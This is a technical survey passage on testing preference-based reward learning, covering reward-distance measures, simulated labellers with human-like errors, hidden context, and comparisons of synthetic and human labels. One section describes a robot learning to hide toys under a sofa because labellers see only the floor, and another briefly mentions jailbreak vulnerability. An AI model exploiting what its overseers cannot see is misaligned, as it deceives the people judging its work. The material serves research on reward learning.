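A learner with no bugs may still fail in a changed environment if the labels contain too little information to determine the reward. Regret labels, for example, have this limitation when the transition probabilities change. The researcher should check in advance whether the generator's labels contain enough information for a correct learner to pass this control.

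### What each measure of recovery can miss

A researcher who knows the ground-truth reward can also compare it with the learned reward directly. A simple comparison of the numbers would count harmless changes as errors, such as potential shaping or doubling every reward. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) to avoid this. It removes the effects of shaping and scale, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

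EPIC distance = √[ (1 − ρ) / 2 ]

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Because it is based on correlation, a moderate distance is little guide to the policy. In the three-action example, with equal weight on each action, the rewards 0, 1.6 and 1.5, which are highest for the wrong action, are at a distance of 0.29 from the true ones. The rewards 0, 0.1 and 5, which are highest for the right action, are at 0.25.

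The EPIC distance also depends on which transitions the researcher chooses. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward network. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the behaviour in the label data (0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that arose when policies trained on the rewards (0.707 versus 0.598). In the feeding task without information about the food, however, the distance was large on both sets of behaviour, at about 0.7, so EPIC detected that error without any policy training.

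The distance between a learned reward and the true reward can also overstate how flawed the learned reward is. In a 10 × 10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that EPIC distances grew when the original policy trained for more than 400,000 steps, while newly trained policies continued to perform well.

Researchers can also count how often the learned policy takes an optimal action. This measure counts all states equally unless the researcher weights them. In the Branching task, a policy can agree with the known policy on nine of the ten choices and earn nothing. A policy can also disagree in many states and still be optimal, because it never visits those states or because several actions are equally good there.

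| Measure | Can look good even though the reward is wrong | Can look poor even though the policy is good |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | The test pairs rarely cover the mistakes | Labels are noisy or many pairs are close |
| EPIC distance | The chosen transitions rarely cover the mistakes | The errors do not change which actions are best |
| Return of the original policy | The data supplied the behaviour, or earlier versions of the reward taught it | Rare with a reliable estimate of the return |
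| Agreement in actions | The policy is right for other reasons, or errs in one crucial state | Several actions are equally good, or the errors are in states it never visits |
| Return of a fresh policy | The task does not need an informative reward, or does not expose the mistakes | Rare with a reliable estimate of the return |

When measured return is bad, the cause may be the optimiser rather than the reward. Measuring return also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a policy for every reward under consideration. Recent work has therefore looked for finer measures that require no training on the learned reward. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, presented at a 2026 conference, Wang, Ou and colleagues propose ranking a series of policies instead of comparing pairs of runs.

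Their method begins with a policy that imitates the rejected runs and shifts it in stages towards the behaviour in the preferred ones. Each stage gives a policy that should be better than the last. The method then ranks the policies by their returns under the learned reward and calculates the correlation between this ranking and the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

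Wang and colleagues tested this score on rewards whose quality they controlled. They started from the true reward, applied potential shaping to it, added a small or large bonus for an unrelated goal, and finally used an uninformative reward. The table shows the results for a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door. STARC generalises EPIC and is shown here as a negative number so that higher is better.

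| Reward | Pairwise agreement | Negative STARC | Ranked policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | −1.32 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | −1.66 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | −1.73 | 0.48 |
| Constant | −1.00 | −1.60 | −0.94 |

A reward that would seriously distract the agent still achieved perfect pairwise agreement. The pairs were too easy because each compared an expert's run with a half-trained policy's, and every informative reward scored the expert's run higher. Ranking several intermediate policies made the test harder, and it then distinguished the rewards and put them in the right order. STARC penalised harmless reward shaping, which in theory it should ignore, so the problem may be how the experiment estimated STARC.

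The constant reward scores −0.94 because a constant again affects the ranking when runs differ in length. Better policies reach the goal sooner in this task, so they collect the positive constant for fewer steps and rank lower.

The ranking method doesn't need the true reward, so a team could also use it with human labels. In a synthetic test, the researcher can more simply take policies of varying quality, measure their true returns and check whether the learned reward ranks them in the same order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is reliable only for behaviour the comparisons cover, and this limitation applies to both versions. None of the policies between a half-trained one and an expert would spin like Tien and colleagues' Reacher, so a reward that favoured spinning could still rank them all correctly. To find that mistake, the researcher would have to train a policy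 on the reward and see what it does.

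## Simulated labellers that make human-like errors

When the preference generator follows the learner's own preference model, the learner's main assumption about the labeller is true by construction. Passing the test then shows that the method works with that labeller, but not how much it depends on the assumption. Real labellers make accidental mistakes, forget the start of a clip, overlook details and disagree with each other. A researcher can build such errors into the generator and leave the ground-truth reward unchanged, so the final score still measures the same thing. It is best to add one type of error at a time, because if a learner fails after two changes, the researcher cannot tell which caused the failure.

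### The B-Pref teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around this idea. One program produces every label, in four steps:

1. If the larger of the two reward sums is below a threshold δ_skip, it discards the pair.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, with the probability given below.
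4. It reverses the result with probability ε.

P(1 beats 2) = exp(β S₁) / (exp(β S₁) + exp(β S₂)),  where S = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ

Here rₜ is the ground-truth reward at step t of a segment with H steps. The constant β controls how consistent the labeller is (it is not the weight of the KL penalty). At β = 0 the labeller chooses either segment with equal probability, and as β approaches infinity it always chooses the one with the larger sum. If γ is below 1, earlier steps count for less, whereas an ordinary discount factor reduces the weight of later ones.

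Lee and colleagues start from a perfect labeller, called Oracle, and define five others that each differ from it in one respect.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always favours the larger sum |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of the labels |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
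| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of each segment |

(The paper's appendix prints ε = 0 for Mistake. This must be a misprint, because it would make Mistake identical to Oracle.)

The threshold for skips and ties rises with the agent's performance, because a fixed threshold would suit some tasks and not others. It is 10% of the current policy's average reward over one segment. For example, if a walking robot earns 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment is worth 20 points on average and the threshold is 2. The Equal teacher then calls two segments equal if their reward sums differ by less than 2.

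The Myopic teacher gives early steps less weight than γ = 0.9 may suggest. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight. Suppose segment A earns 1 point per step for the first 40 steps and nothing afterwards, while segment B earns nothing for the first 40 steps and then 1 point per step. The true sums are 40 for A and 10 for B, but the weighted sums are 3.4 and 6.5, so the teacher always prefers B, the worse segment.

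### Which errors did the most damage

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO as the optimiser. They used two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, by the widest margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that can label the worse option as better. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) single out Mistake as especially harmful across environments and interpret the same experiments as evidence that performance can fall dramatically when 10% of labels are wrong.

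On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal led to better policies than Oracle did. Equal probably helps because a tie indicates that the difference in reward is small. Oracle names a winner with full confidence even if the difference is 0.01 points, and the learner is then trained to fit a gap that hardly exists.

With the same robot, Lee and colleagues found that asking about the pairs the learner was least sure of produced better policies than asking about random pairs, even though the Equal teacher called more of those pairs ties. Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar rule worsened performance on some tasks, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

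Random mistakes are so harmful because they have little chance to average out. With unlimited labels on every pair, a 10% error rate would leave the better segment with 90% of the wins, and the order of the segments would survive. But PEBBLE used only 500 to 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks. The program also draws new pairs of segments each time, so the same pair almost never gets further labels that could correct a wrong one. A large reward network can also memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones. Lee and colleagues tried softening each label from 1 to 0.95, based on Christiano and colleagues' assumption about random answers, and gained very little on the walking task where they tested it. That assumption also understates the error rate, because a labeller who answers at random 10% of the time gets half of those answers right by luck, so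 only 5% of the labels are wrong.

Cheng and colleagues instead try to find the wrong labels. Their method relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Suppose that early in training the loss on every correct label is at most 0.1. The network then gives each true winner a probability of at least exp(−0.1), or 0.905. Reversing such a label gives the named winner a probability of at most 0.095, so the loss is at least 2.35. The method drops labels whose loss exceeds a threshold of about this size, but reverses those above a second, higher threshold. The first threshold is looser at the start, because the policy keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour on which even correct labels can have a high loss. On six simulated robot tasks with randomly reversed labels, the method did significantly better than earlier ones.

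Cheng and colleagues chose the Mistake teacher because they expect a method that solves the hardest case to work on easier ones too. That is doubtful, because errors differ in kind as well as in difficulty. The filter works if errors are rare and follow no pattern, but a Myopic teacher's errors do follow one. The network will learn that pattern, and the filter may then discard the correct labels as exceptions. A method that works with the Mistake teacher therefore still needs to be tested with systematic errors.

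Random mistakes also do lasting harm when the objective includes a KL penalty, because the optimal policy then depends on the sizes of reward differences. In the three-action example, if the generator draws labels from the Bradley–Terry model and then reverses 10% of them, the better action's share of wins falls from 73.1% to 68.5% when the rewards differ by 1, and from 88.1% to 80.5% when they differ by 2. A learner that does not allow for mistakes ends with rewards of about 0, 0.74 and 1.47, however many labels it gets. These rewards are in the right order, so the optimal policy without a KL penalty is still correct. With a KL penalty of β = 1, however, the learner picks the best action 58.5% of the time instead of 66.5%. A learner that includes the 10% error rate in its preference model recovers the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 exactly.

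### Setting the amount of noise

The Stoc teacher always uses β = 1, but the number of wrong labels it gives depends on the units of the reward. If two segments have reward sums of 25 and 30, the teacher prefers the better one with probability 0.993, so its labels are almost noiseless. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the task and its optimal policy unchanged, but it lowers that probability to 0.512 and makes the labels almost useless. The noise also changes during training, because an agent that earns very little produces segments with similar sums. Two benchmarks that both use β = 1 may therefore test very different labellers.

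Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, make the same point about their software for tuning robots, such as walking exoskeletons, to a user's preferences. They divide the difference in utility by a noise parameter, and the right value for that parameter depends on both the expected noise and the range of the utility function. Their software also has separate settings for the noise in the synthetic labels and the noise the learner assumes, so a researcher can make the two differ on purpose.

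If the generator is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner doubles its rewards to compensate. This disagreement is harmless unless the objective includes a KL penalty, in which case the policy moves too far from its starting point. Collecting more labels only narrows the learner's estimate around the wrong scale.

To compare noise across tasks, a researcher can fix the share of labels that go to the better option and scale the reward to match. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, did this for three simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient and controlling vehicles on a motorway. The rewards have very different scales. The insulin reward falls by 10¹³ points if the patient dies, while the pandemic reward falls by a tenth of a point per step under the strictest lockdown.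 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescaled each reward until the average Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the better run was 0.9 over a set of recorded runs. If every pair of runs differed by 5 points, for instance, they would multiply the reward by log(9)/5, or about 0.44.

An average of 0.9 could come from a labeller with a 10% chance of error on every pair, like a careless person, or from one who is always right on 80% of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, like a careful person who sometimes faces a close call. The error rate in this study's training labels may also have differed from 10%, because the scale was set using recorded runs but the labels compared imaginary ones. The method described each imaginary run by a few totals, such as the number of critically ill patients, and chose runs because the learner was uncertain about them.

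Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the learned reward ranked recorded runs, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward and 0 means no relation. On one of the two traffic rewards, 2,000 noisy labels gave a score of 0.90, the same as 1,000 noiseless ones. The researchers did not train policies on the learned rewards because training was too expensive, so the result concerns the ranking of runs, not recovery.

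### Regret labels and a learner that expects summed reward

A more basic mismatch arises when the labeller judges by a different quantity from the one the learner assumes. In the delivery grids, learners did worse when trained on labels from a preference model other than the one they assumed. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain what happens when the labels are based on regret but the learner assumes they are based on summed reward. They consider this the usual situation with human labels.

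The learner fits one number to each action so that the sums of those numbers explain the labels. If the labels come from regret, the numbers that fit are the negative regrets, known as optimal advantages, which are 0 for an optimal action and less than 0 for any other. The learner then plans ahead as if these numbers were rewards.

If the numbers are exact, this mistake does not change the optimal policy. The best action in every state has a reward of 0, so the best possible return from any state is also 0. The agent therefore only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward, which is the optimal action in the original task. The discount factor makes no difference. The learned numbers can be easier to learn from because the agent can identify the best action from the immediate reward alone. On 100 grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from them than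 from the true reward.

The trouble comes from the added-constant ambiguity. When all segments have the same length, the labels can't be used to tell whether the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 or some other number c. In the maze where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A learner may instead assign them c and c − 2, so that walking one step away and one step back earns 2c − 2. The agent heads for the exit if c is below 1, but if c is above 1 it gains by repeating those two steps forever and never leaves. More labels do not help, because they contain no information about c.

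Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 synthetic labels. In each run they used the same learned numbers to build two policies. One took the action with the highest number in each state, so adding a constant to every number could not affect it. The other treated the numbers as rewards and planned ahead. The two policies performed equally well in 1,005 runs. For the other 75, Knox and colleagues predicted which policy would do better by checking whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. If it could, planning ahead should make it avoid the end of the episode, and otherwise it should seek the end. Planning ahead should therefore help or hurt depending on whether ending the episode was right for that grid. The prediction was correct in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both policies were close to optimal.

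One remedy is for the learner to subtract the highest number in each state, so that the best action is always worth 0. With this change, the two policies performed identically on all 90 grids. But the subtraction could change the optimal policy if the labels came from summed reward, so it is safe only when the researcher knows that regret produced them. The other remedy is to include segments that continue after the end of an episode, where every step earns 0. This gives the learner a fixed point of comparison without committing it to either model. On 30 grids, it moved the best action's value closer to 0 in most states, though not all the way. According to the paper's text, it also improved the policies that plan ahead, but according to one caption, the gain was in the other policies.

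Developers often train a chatbot to maximise the learned score of its next reply and ignore the rest of the conversation. By the same analysis, this is correct if labellers judged by regret, because the score already reflects how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. It would be short-sighted if they judged only the reply's immediate reward. Knox and colleagues still warn against relying on the summed-reward assumption, because a bias towards or against ending the task is common even with the longer segments.

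A researcher who has the optimal values can reproduce this mismatch by generating labels from regret and leaving the learner unchanged. The task should include episodes that can end early, because fixed-length episodes would hide the main way the method fails.

### Several kinds of labeller in one dataset

So far a single labeller has answered every question. Real datasets combine many people's answers, and the learner usually has no record of who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but does not appear in the training data. It proves that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

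Suppose 60% of the labels come from one kind of labeller and 40% from another, and the ground-truth reward is the average over all labels. The two kinds of labeller value three options as follows.

| Option | First kind (60%) | Second kind (40%) | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Each labeller always names the option they value more, and all three pairs appear equally often. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons and beats C in 60% of theirs. B beats A in 40% but beats C every time, so its average win rate is 70%, the highest of the three. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the learner picks B. The normalised return is −0.35, worse than random choice. With a million labels the learner would still pick B, because the percentages would stay the same.

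The error would also be hard to find by looking at the labels, because no labeller made a mistake. It depends on C, an option nobody would choose. If the dataset left out C, A would beat B in 60% of labels and the learner would be right.

*Distributional Preference Learning* also points out that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the first group could claim to prefer C to B. B would then beat C in only 40% of labels, its average would fall to 40%, and A would come first with 60%. The lie happens to improve the result, but a group whose favourite is bad for everyone else could lie in the same way.

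The paper's remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number. Option A would then have a wide spread, because some labellers rank it first and others last. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context in the data and made the models significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Developers can use a wide spread to spot disagreement, but they still have to decide whose preferences should count and by how much.

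A synthetic test requires that decision too. Different kinds of labeller have different rewards, so the researcher has to specify how to combine them before there is a known policy to recover. The researcher could use the average, as in the example, or the reward of the worst-off group, which would make B the best option. Filtering out mistakes would make matters worse if one group were small, because consistent answers from 10% of labellers can look just like a 10% error rate.

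### Labellers who see only part of the behaviour

A labeller may also judge carefully and honestly but lack some of the facts, a problem Lang and co-authors studied in 2024. Suppose a robot has to tidy a room, and the labeller sees only a video of the floor. The robot can put the toys in a box, push them under the sofa or do nothing. A tidy room is worth 10 points, and the robot loses 2 points for the time it takes to use the box or 1 point for the sofa.

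| Behaviour | Value on the video | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Toys in the box | 8 | 8 |
| Toys under the sofa | 9 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the video, hiding the toys looks like faster tidying. With enough Bradley–Terry labels, the learner recovers the values in the middle column up to a constant, and the robot hides the toys. The learned reward predicts fresh labels as well as any reward could, because the same labeller supplies them, and collecting more labels increases the learner's confidence in the wrong reward.

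The labels would be the same whether hiding the toys carried a 100-point penalty or was a perfectly good way to tidy, so no algorithm could identify the optimal policy from the labels alone. But the labeller's expectations can change what the learner chooses. A labeller who suspected that four out of five very quick clean-ups were fake would value the second behaviour at 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1, and the learner would choose the box. The generator therefore needs a rule for what the labeller assumes about events the video does not show, and the researcher should try more than one rule.

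The simplest way to build such a test is to leave one term of the ground-truth reward out of the labels but keep it in the final score. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, for example, a researcher could restore the penalties for joint forces in the final score only. The drop in the score would show how much the part labellers can't see matters. A small drop suggests that video clips are adequate for human labelling on that task, but if the drop is large, the team should show labellers more than the clips before paying for labels.

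### Whether invented errors resemble real ones

These labellers' errors are invented, so a method that copes with them may still fail with people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their simulated teachers models real behaviour exactly, and suggest combining several types of error once the effect of each is clear. Real errors may also depend on things no formula includes, such as boredom or a confusing camera angle.

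The objection is strongest against using a single simulated labeller to predict results with people. It is weaker if the researcher varies the size of each error and records where the method fails. A method that fails when 5% of the labels are wrong is a poor choice for almost any group of labellers, whether or not their mistakes are random, while one that still works at 30% has some margin even if the model of the mistakes is crude.

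A better answer is to fit the generator to human choices. This requires a small number of labels from people who know the reward, like the participants whom Knox and colleagues taught their driving task in 2022. Suppose people pick the better segment in 80% of pairs whose sums differ by 2 points, and in 90% of pairs whose sums differ by 10. Adjusting β alone can't fit both rates, because the first requires β = 0.69, which predicts almost no errors on the second. Adding a 10% mistake rate and raising β to 0.97 fits both. The researcher can estimate the mistake rate from the easy pairs and then β from the hard ones, and should then check the fitted generator on human labels not used in the fitting.

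Language models can also provide simulated labels. However, the AlpacaFarm results showed that such a labeller can agree well with people on individual answers without making the human errors that matter in training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues described a known reward in words, gave the description to a language model and took the majority of three answers as the label for each pair. On one pandemic reward, the resulting ranking score was 0.32 even with a very detailed description, compared with 0.73 for noisy labels computed from the reward. On one insulin reward, the language model's labels gave 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the noisy labels. Part of the difference may come from the fitting, since the study treats language-model labels as noiseless. Even so, a noise formula with one average error rate would not have predicted that the language model would do so much worse on one task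 and slightly better on another. These results do not show how people would label the same pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave that to future work, and note that people may not be able to judge imaginary runs that could never happen.

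## Direct comparisons of synthetic and human labels

A synthetic test can predict results with people only if the two kinds of label, or the results of training on them, are similar in some way. People and the program might pick the same winner in the same pair. Training on either kind of label might produce policies with similar returns under the ground-truth reward. Or the better of two methods with synthetic labels might also be the better one with human labels.

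None of these guarantees the others, as the three-action example shows. Suppose the program always picks the action with the higher reward and all three pairs are equally common. If people disagree with the program about only one pair, the labels match in 67% of comparisons. If that pair is A and B, the learner still picks C. If it is B and C, the learner picks B and its normalised return falls from 1 to 0. The ranking of methods can stay the same even when their performance changes. Two methods might score 0.9 and 0.8 with synthetic labels but 0.6 and 0.5 with human labels, in which case the synthetic test would identify the better method but greatly overestimate its performance.

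### A crowd and a program label the same robot

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared synthetic labels with human labels, and also compared the policies trained on them. A simulated two-legged robot had to stand, walk or run. For each task they trained one policy on synthetic labels, one on human labels and one on the true reward, with ten seeds and 500,000 training steps. The two preference learners used the reward-learning technique from REED and each received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000.

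Fifty people judged each pair after reading a description of the task, and the majority answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers. The program labelled the clip with the larger sum of rewards as the better one. The majority answer of 50 people is much more reliable than the labels most teams can afford. If each person picked the better clip 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would pick it about 90% of the time.

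The scores below are ratios to the true-reward policy's reward, averaged over training as in the work on REED.

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Whole period up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
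| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because the robot had explored without any information about the task and everyone labelled the same clips. Human labels led to better policies on all three tasks, though only slightly better on running. The true-reward policy had probably learned very little about running by that stage, so matching it with a score of 1.01 doesn't mean that the robot could run.

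The early advantage did not last. Over the whole period up to the last round, the two kinds of label gave almost identical scores. After labelling stopped, the policies trained on synthetic labels scored higher, by a wide margin on standing. This gap may come from the labels, the clips or both, because after the first round each learner selected clips from its own behaviour. Training another policy on synthetic labels for the clips that the crowd saw would help to separate the two effects.

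### Ties and disagreements

In the first round, the crowd and the program gave the same label to 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures probably understate how often they agreed about which clip was better, because the crowd called some pairs ties and each of those counts as a mismatch. The program never recorded a tie, since two different clips almost never have exactly equal sums. For example, if the crowd called 20% of pairs ties and agreed with the program on 90% of the rest, their labels would match on 72% of all pairs.

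Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels did better in the first round because of the ties. At that stage the robot moves more or less at random, and many pairs show two equally poor attempts. This explanation fits Lee and colleagues' result with a simulated labeller that reports ties. It remains a conjecture because Metcalf and colleagues did not include a program that labels close pairs as equal, although one would take almost no effort to add.

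The labels agreed least on running, where the policies differed least, and most on walking, where the policies differed most. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that policies can perform alike even when the labels often differ.

The paper is less convincing on why human labels fell behind at the end. It argues that people find it harder to guide a robot that has nearly mastered the task. However, agreement among the labellers (Fleiss' κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, which the paper elsewhere takes as a sign that the choice was getting easier. The labellers may also have increasingly agreed on a standard of their own that differed from the reward. The policy trained on their labels for walking ran, with both feet off the ground, so they may not have had a strict idea of walking in mind.

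Training on the pairs with the highest human agreement did not consistently beat training on random pairs. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, which scored 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 on the three tasks. Policies trained on a random 100 scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01, and those trained on the 100 with the lowest agreement scored 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87. Pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way are probably the obvious ones, which give the learner little information about finer differences. A team that discards contested human labels to make its data more like synthetic labels may therefore lose useful information.

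Metcalf and colleagues still endorse synthetic labels for developing methods and testing their parts, because the policies performed so similarly until the last round. They warn that conclusions about final performance may not carry over. Their endorsement goes further than their evidence. Developing a method requires choosing between versions of it, so the versions need to rank alike under both kinds of label, which their study could not test because it covered only one method.

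### Games and recorded data

The two kinds of label often lead to similar policies on other tasks too. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) compared crowd-sourced labels with synthetic ones on D4RL, the collection of recorded behaviour, and found them competitive in most environments, averaging over three seeds. This evidence is weak without a null-reward control, because on the D4RL datasets where Shin and colleagues got good policies from a constant reward, human and synthetic labels would give similar scores even if one set were worthless.

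Atari games provide better evidence, and their results vary more. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) tested a method that learns from demonstrations and comparisons. Human and synthetic labels performed similarly in most games. Human labels did better only in BeamRider, and they did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The paper attributes most of these differences to people trying to reward useful intermediate steps as well as points scored. This probably helped in BeamRider, but in the three other games it led to rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner was also very sensitive to wrong labels. Rewarding intermediate steps also explains why Christiano and colleagues got better results from human labels than from synthetic ones on Enduro. Researchers cannot use synthetic labels based only on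 points to predict whether this habit will help or hurt, so a small pilot with people is more informative than another synthetic run on tasks where labellers are likely to reward partial progress.

### People who know the reward

The human and synthetic labels for the walking robot may have differed because people had a different goal from the one the reward encodes, or because they had the same goal but judged the clips by a different rule. Researchers can separate these explanations by teaching people the reward before asking for their preferences. Knox and colleagues used this design for their driving task and describe it as a common pattern in research on human feedback.

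Labels from people who know the reward are a useful step between a program's labels and those of ordinary labellers. The researcher still knows the reward, so they can compute the optimal policy and work out what any preference model predicts for each pair. Replacing synthetic labels with these human ones changes how the reward is turned into preferences but keeps the goal the same. If a method works with the program's labels but fails with labels from people who know the reward, the likely cause is its preference model or its tolerance for labelling mistakes. If it works with both but fails with ordinary labellers, the problem may be the goal itself, because people may disagree about it or want something that the learner's reward cannot represent.

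The separation depends on how well people learn the reward. Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people, then removed 58 who did poorly on a test of understanding and another 35 who had at least once preferred driving into a sheep, which loses 50 points and ends the episode. The remaining 50 people gave the 1,812 preferences. The second filter required checking people's answers against the reward, which a team generally could not do if the reward were unknown. Results from carefully selected labellers are probably better than an ordinary team should expect.

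Because the true reward was known, the researchers could test which preference model best predicts people's choices. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret was clearly better, but neither model predicted people's choices closely. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of about 57% would also have a loss of 0.57.

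Knox and colleagues then let the data determine how much weight people gave to three things: the best return available from where a segment starts, the reward earned within it, and the best return available from where it ends. Scaled so that the reward within the segment has a weight of 1, the results were:

| | Value of the start | Reward within | Value of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
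| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People cared about where a segment led almost as much as about the reward within it, but they only half corrected for how good the starting position was. The model fitted with these weights had a loss of 0.55. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models' predictions. A researcher could use the fitted weights to generate synthetic labels for testing a method, and these would resemble people's labels at least in how they weigh a segment's reward, start and end.

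In the same study, synthetic labels helped the researchers repair a failure with human labels. On the first 1,437 of the 1,812 human preferences, the partial-return learner's normalised return was −12.7, far worse than random choice, while the regret learner reached 0.999. The researchers investigated the failure with synthetic labels and suspected that the data lacked certain kinds of pair, including pairs whose segments end at different times. After they collected human labels on such pairs, the partial-return learner also became near optimal. When they later removed only the segments that end early, its return fell back to −12.7.

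The added-constant ambiguity caused the failure. It arises from the choice of pairs and the preference model, so it would affect the learner whoever supplied the labels. Such failures should carry over from synthetic to human labels more reliably than failures that depend on how a particular labeller makes mistakes.

### Training people to fit the preference model

If people do not follow the rule that a method assumes, a team can change the rule or try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* examines the second option with the same driving task. All participants learned the reward first. The researchers then tried to move their answers towards either partial return or regret, without changing what they wanted, in three ways:

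- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip. This only works in an experiment, because it requires the true reward.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to judge by it.
- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

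The table compares each group with a control group. The last column shows how often the learned reward produced a near-optimal policy, judged from graphs.

| Intervention | Target model | Did the labels fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the same task | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
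| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Yes, by a small amount | Yes |
| | Regret | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

Training people to judge by partial return made their labels fit the learner's assumption better but made the learned reward worse. (The paper's conclusion says that all the training improved the learned rewards, but its results contradict this.) The paper attributes the worse reward to the ambiguities of partial return. Synthetic labels computed by the same rule for the same pairs should contain those ambiguities, so a test with them could have exposed the problem before anyone trained the labellers. Training people to label more like the generator is therefore worthwhile only if the method works with that generator's labels.

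Training for regret on one task did not carry over to a second task, where the agent was a spaceship. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is hard to calculate and participants reported more difficulty concentrating. The control group also already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. Wording can have unintended effects too. In a version of the driving task with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the outcome. The question moved their labels significantly towards regret, which was not the target.

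The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had nine or ten. The statistical tests treat every label as independent, but labels from the same person probably aren't, so the significant results from the smaller groups are less certain than they appear. Still, changing the question is easy, and a team could include two versions in a pilot.

### Whether the better method stays better

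Knox and colleagues provide one test of whether methods rank the same with synthetic and human labels. The regret learner outperformed the partial-return learner with synthetic labels, and it did so again with sets of about 18 to 90 human labels. With about 180 or more human labels, both learners were always near optimal, though the regret learner's return was almost always a little higher. The researchers had also used synthetic labels for the same grid to choose settings such as the learning rate, and those settings worked with the human data.

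The ranking held with human labels, but partly because the researchers had given each learner synthetic labels from its own preference model. The results with mismatched labels imply that the partial-return learner would have ranked first if both had received labels computed from partial return. With human labels, the regret learner ranked first because people's choices were closer to regret. When two methods make different assumptions about the labeller, a synthetic ranking is trustworthy only to the extent that the label generator resembles people in that respect.

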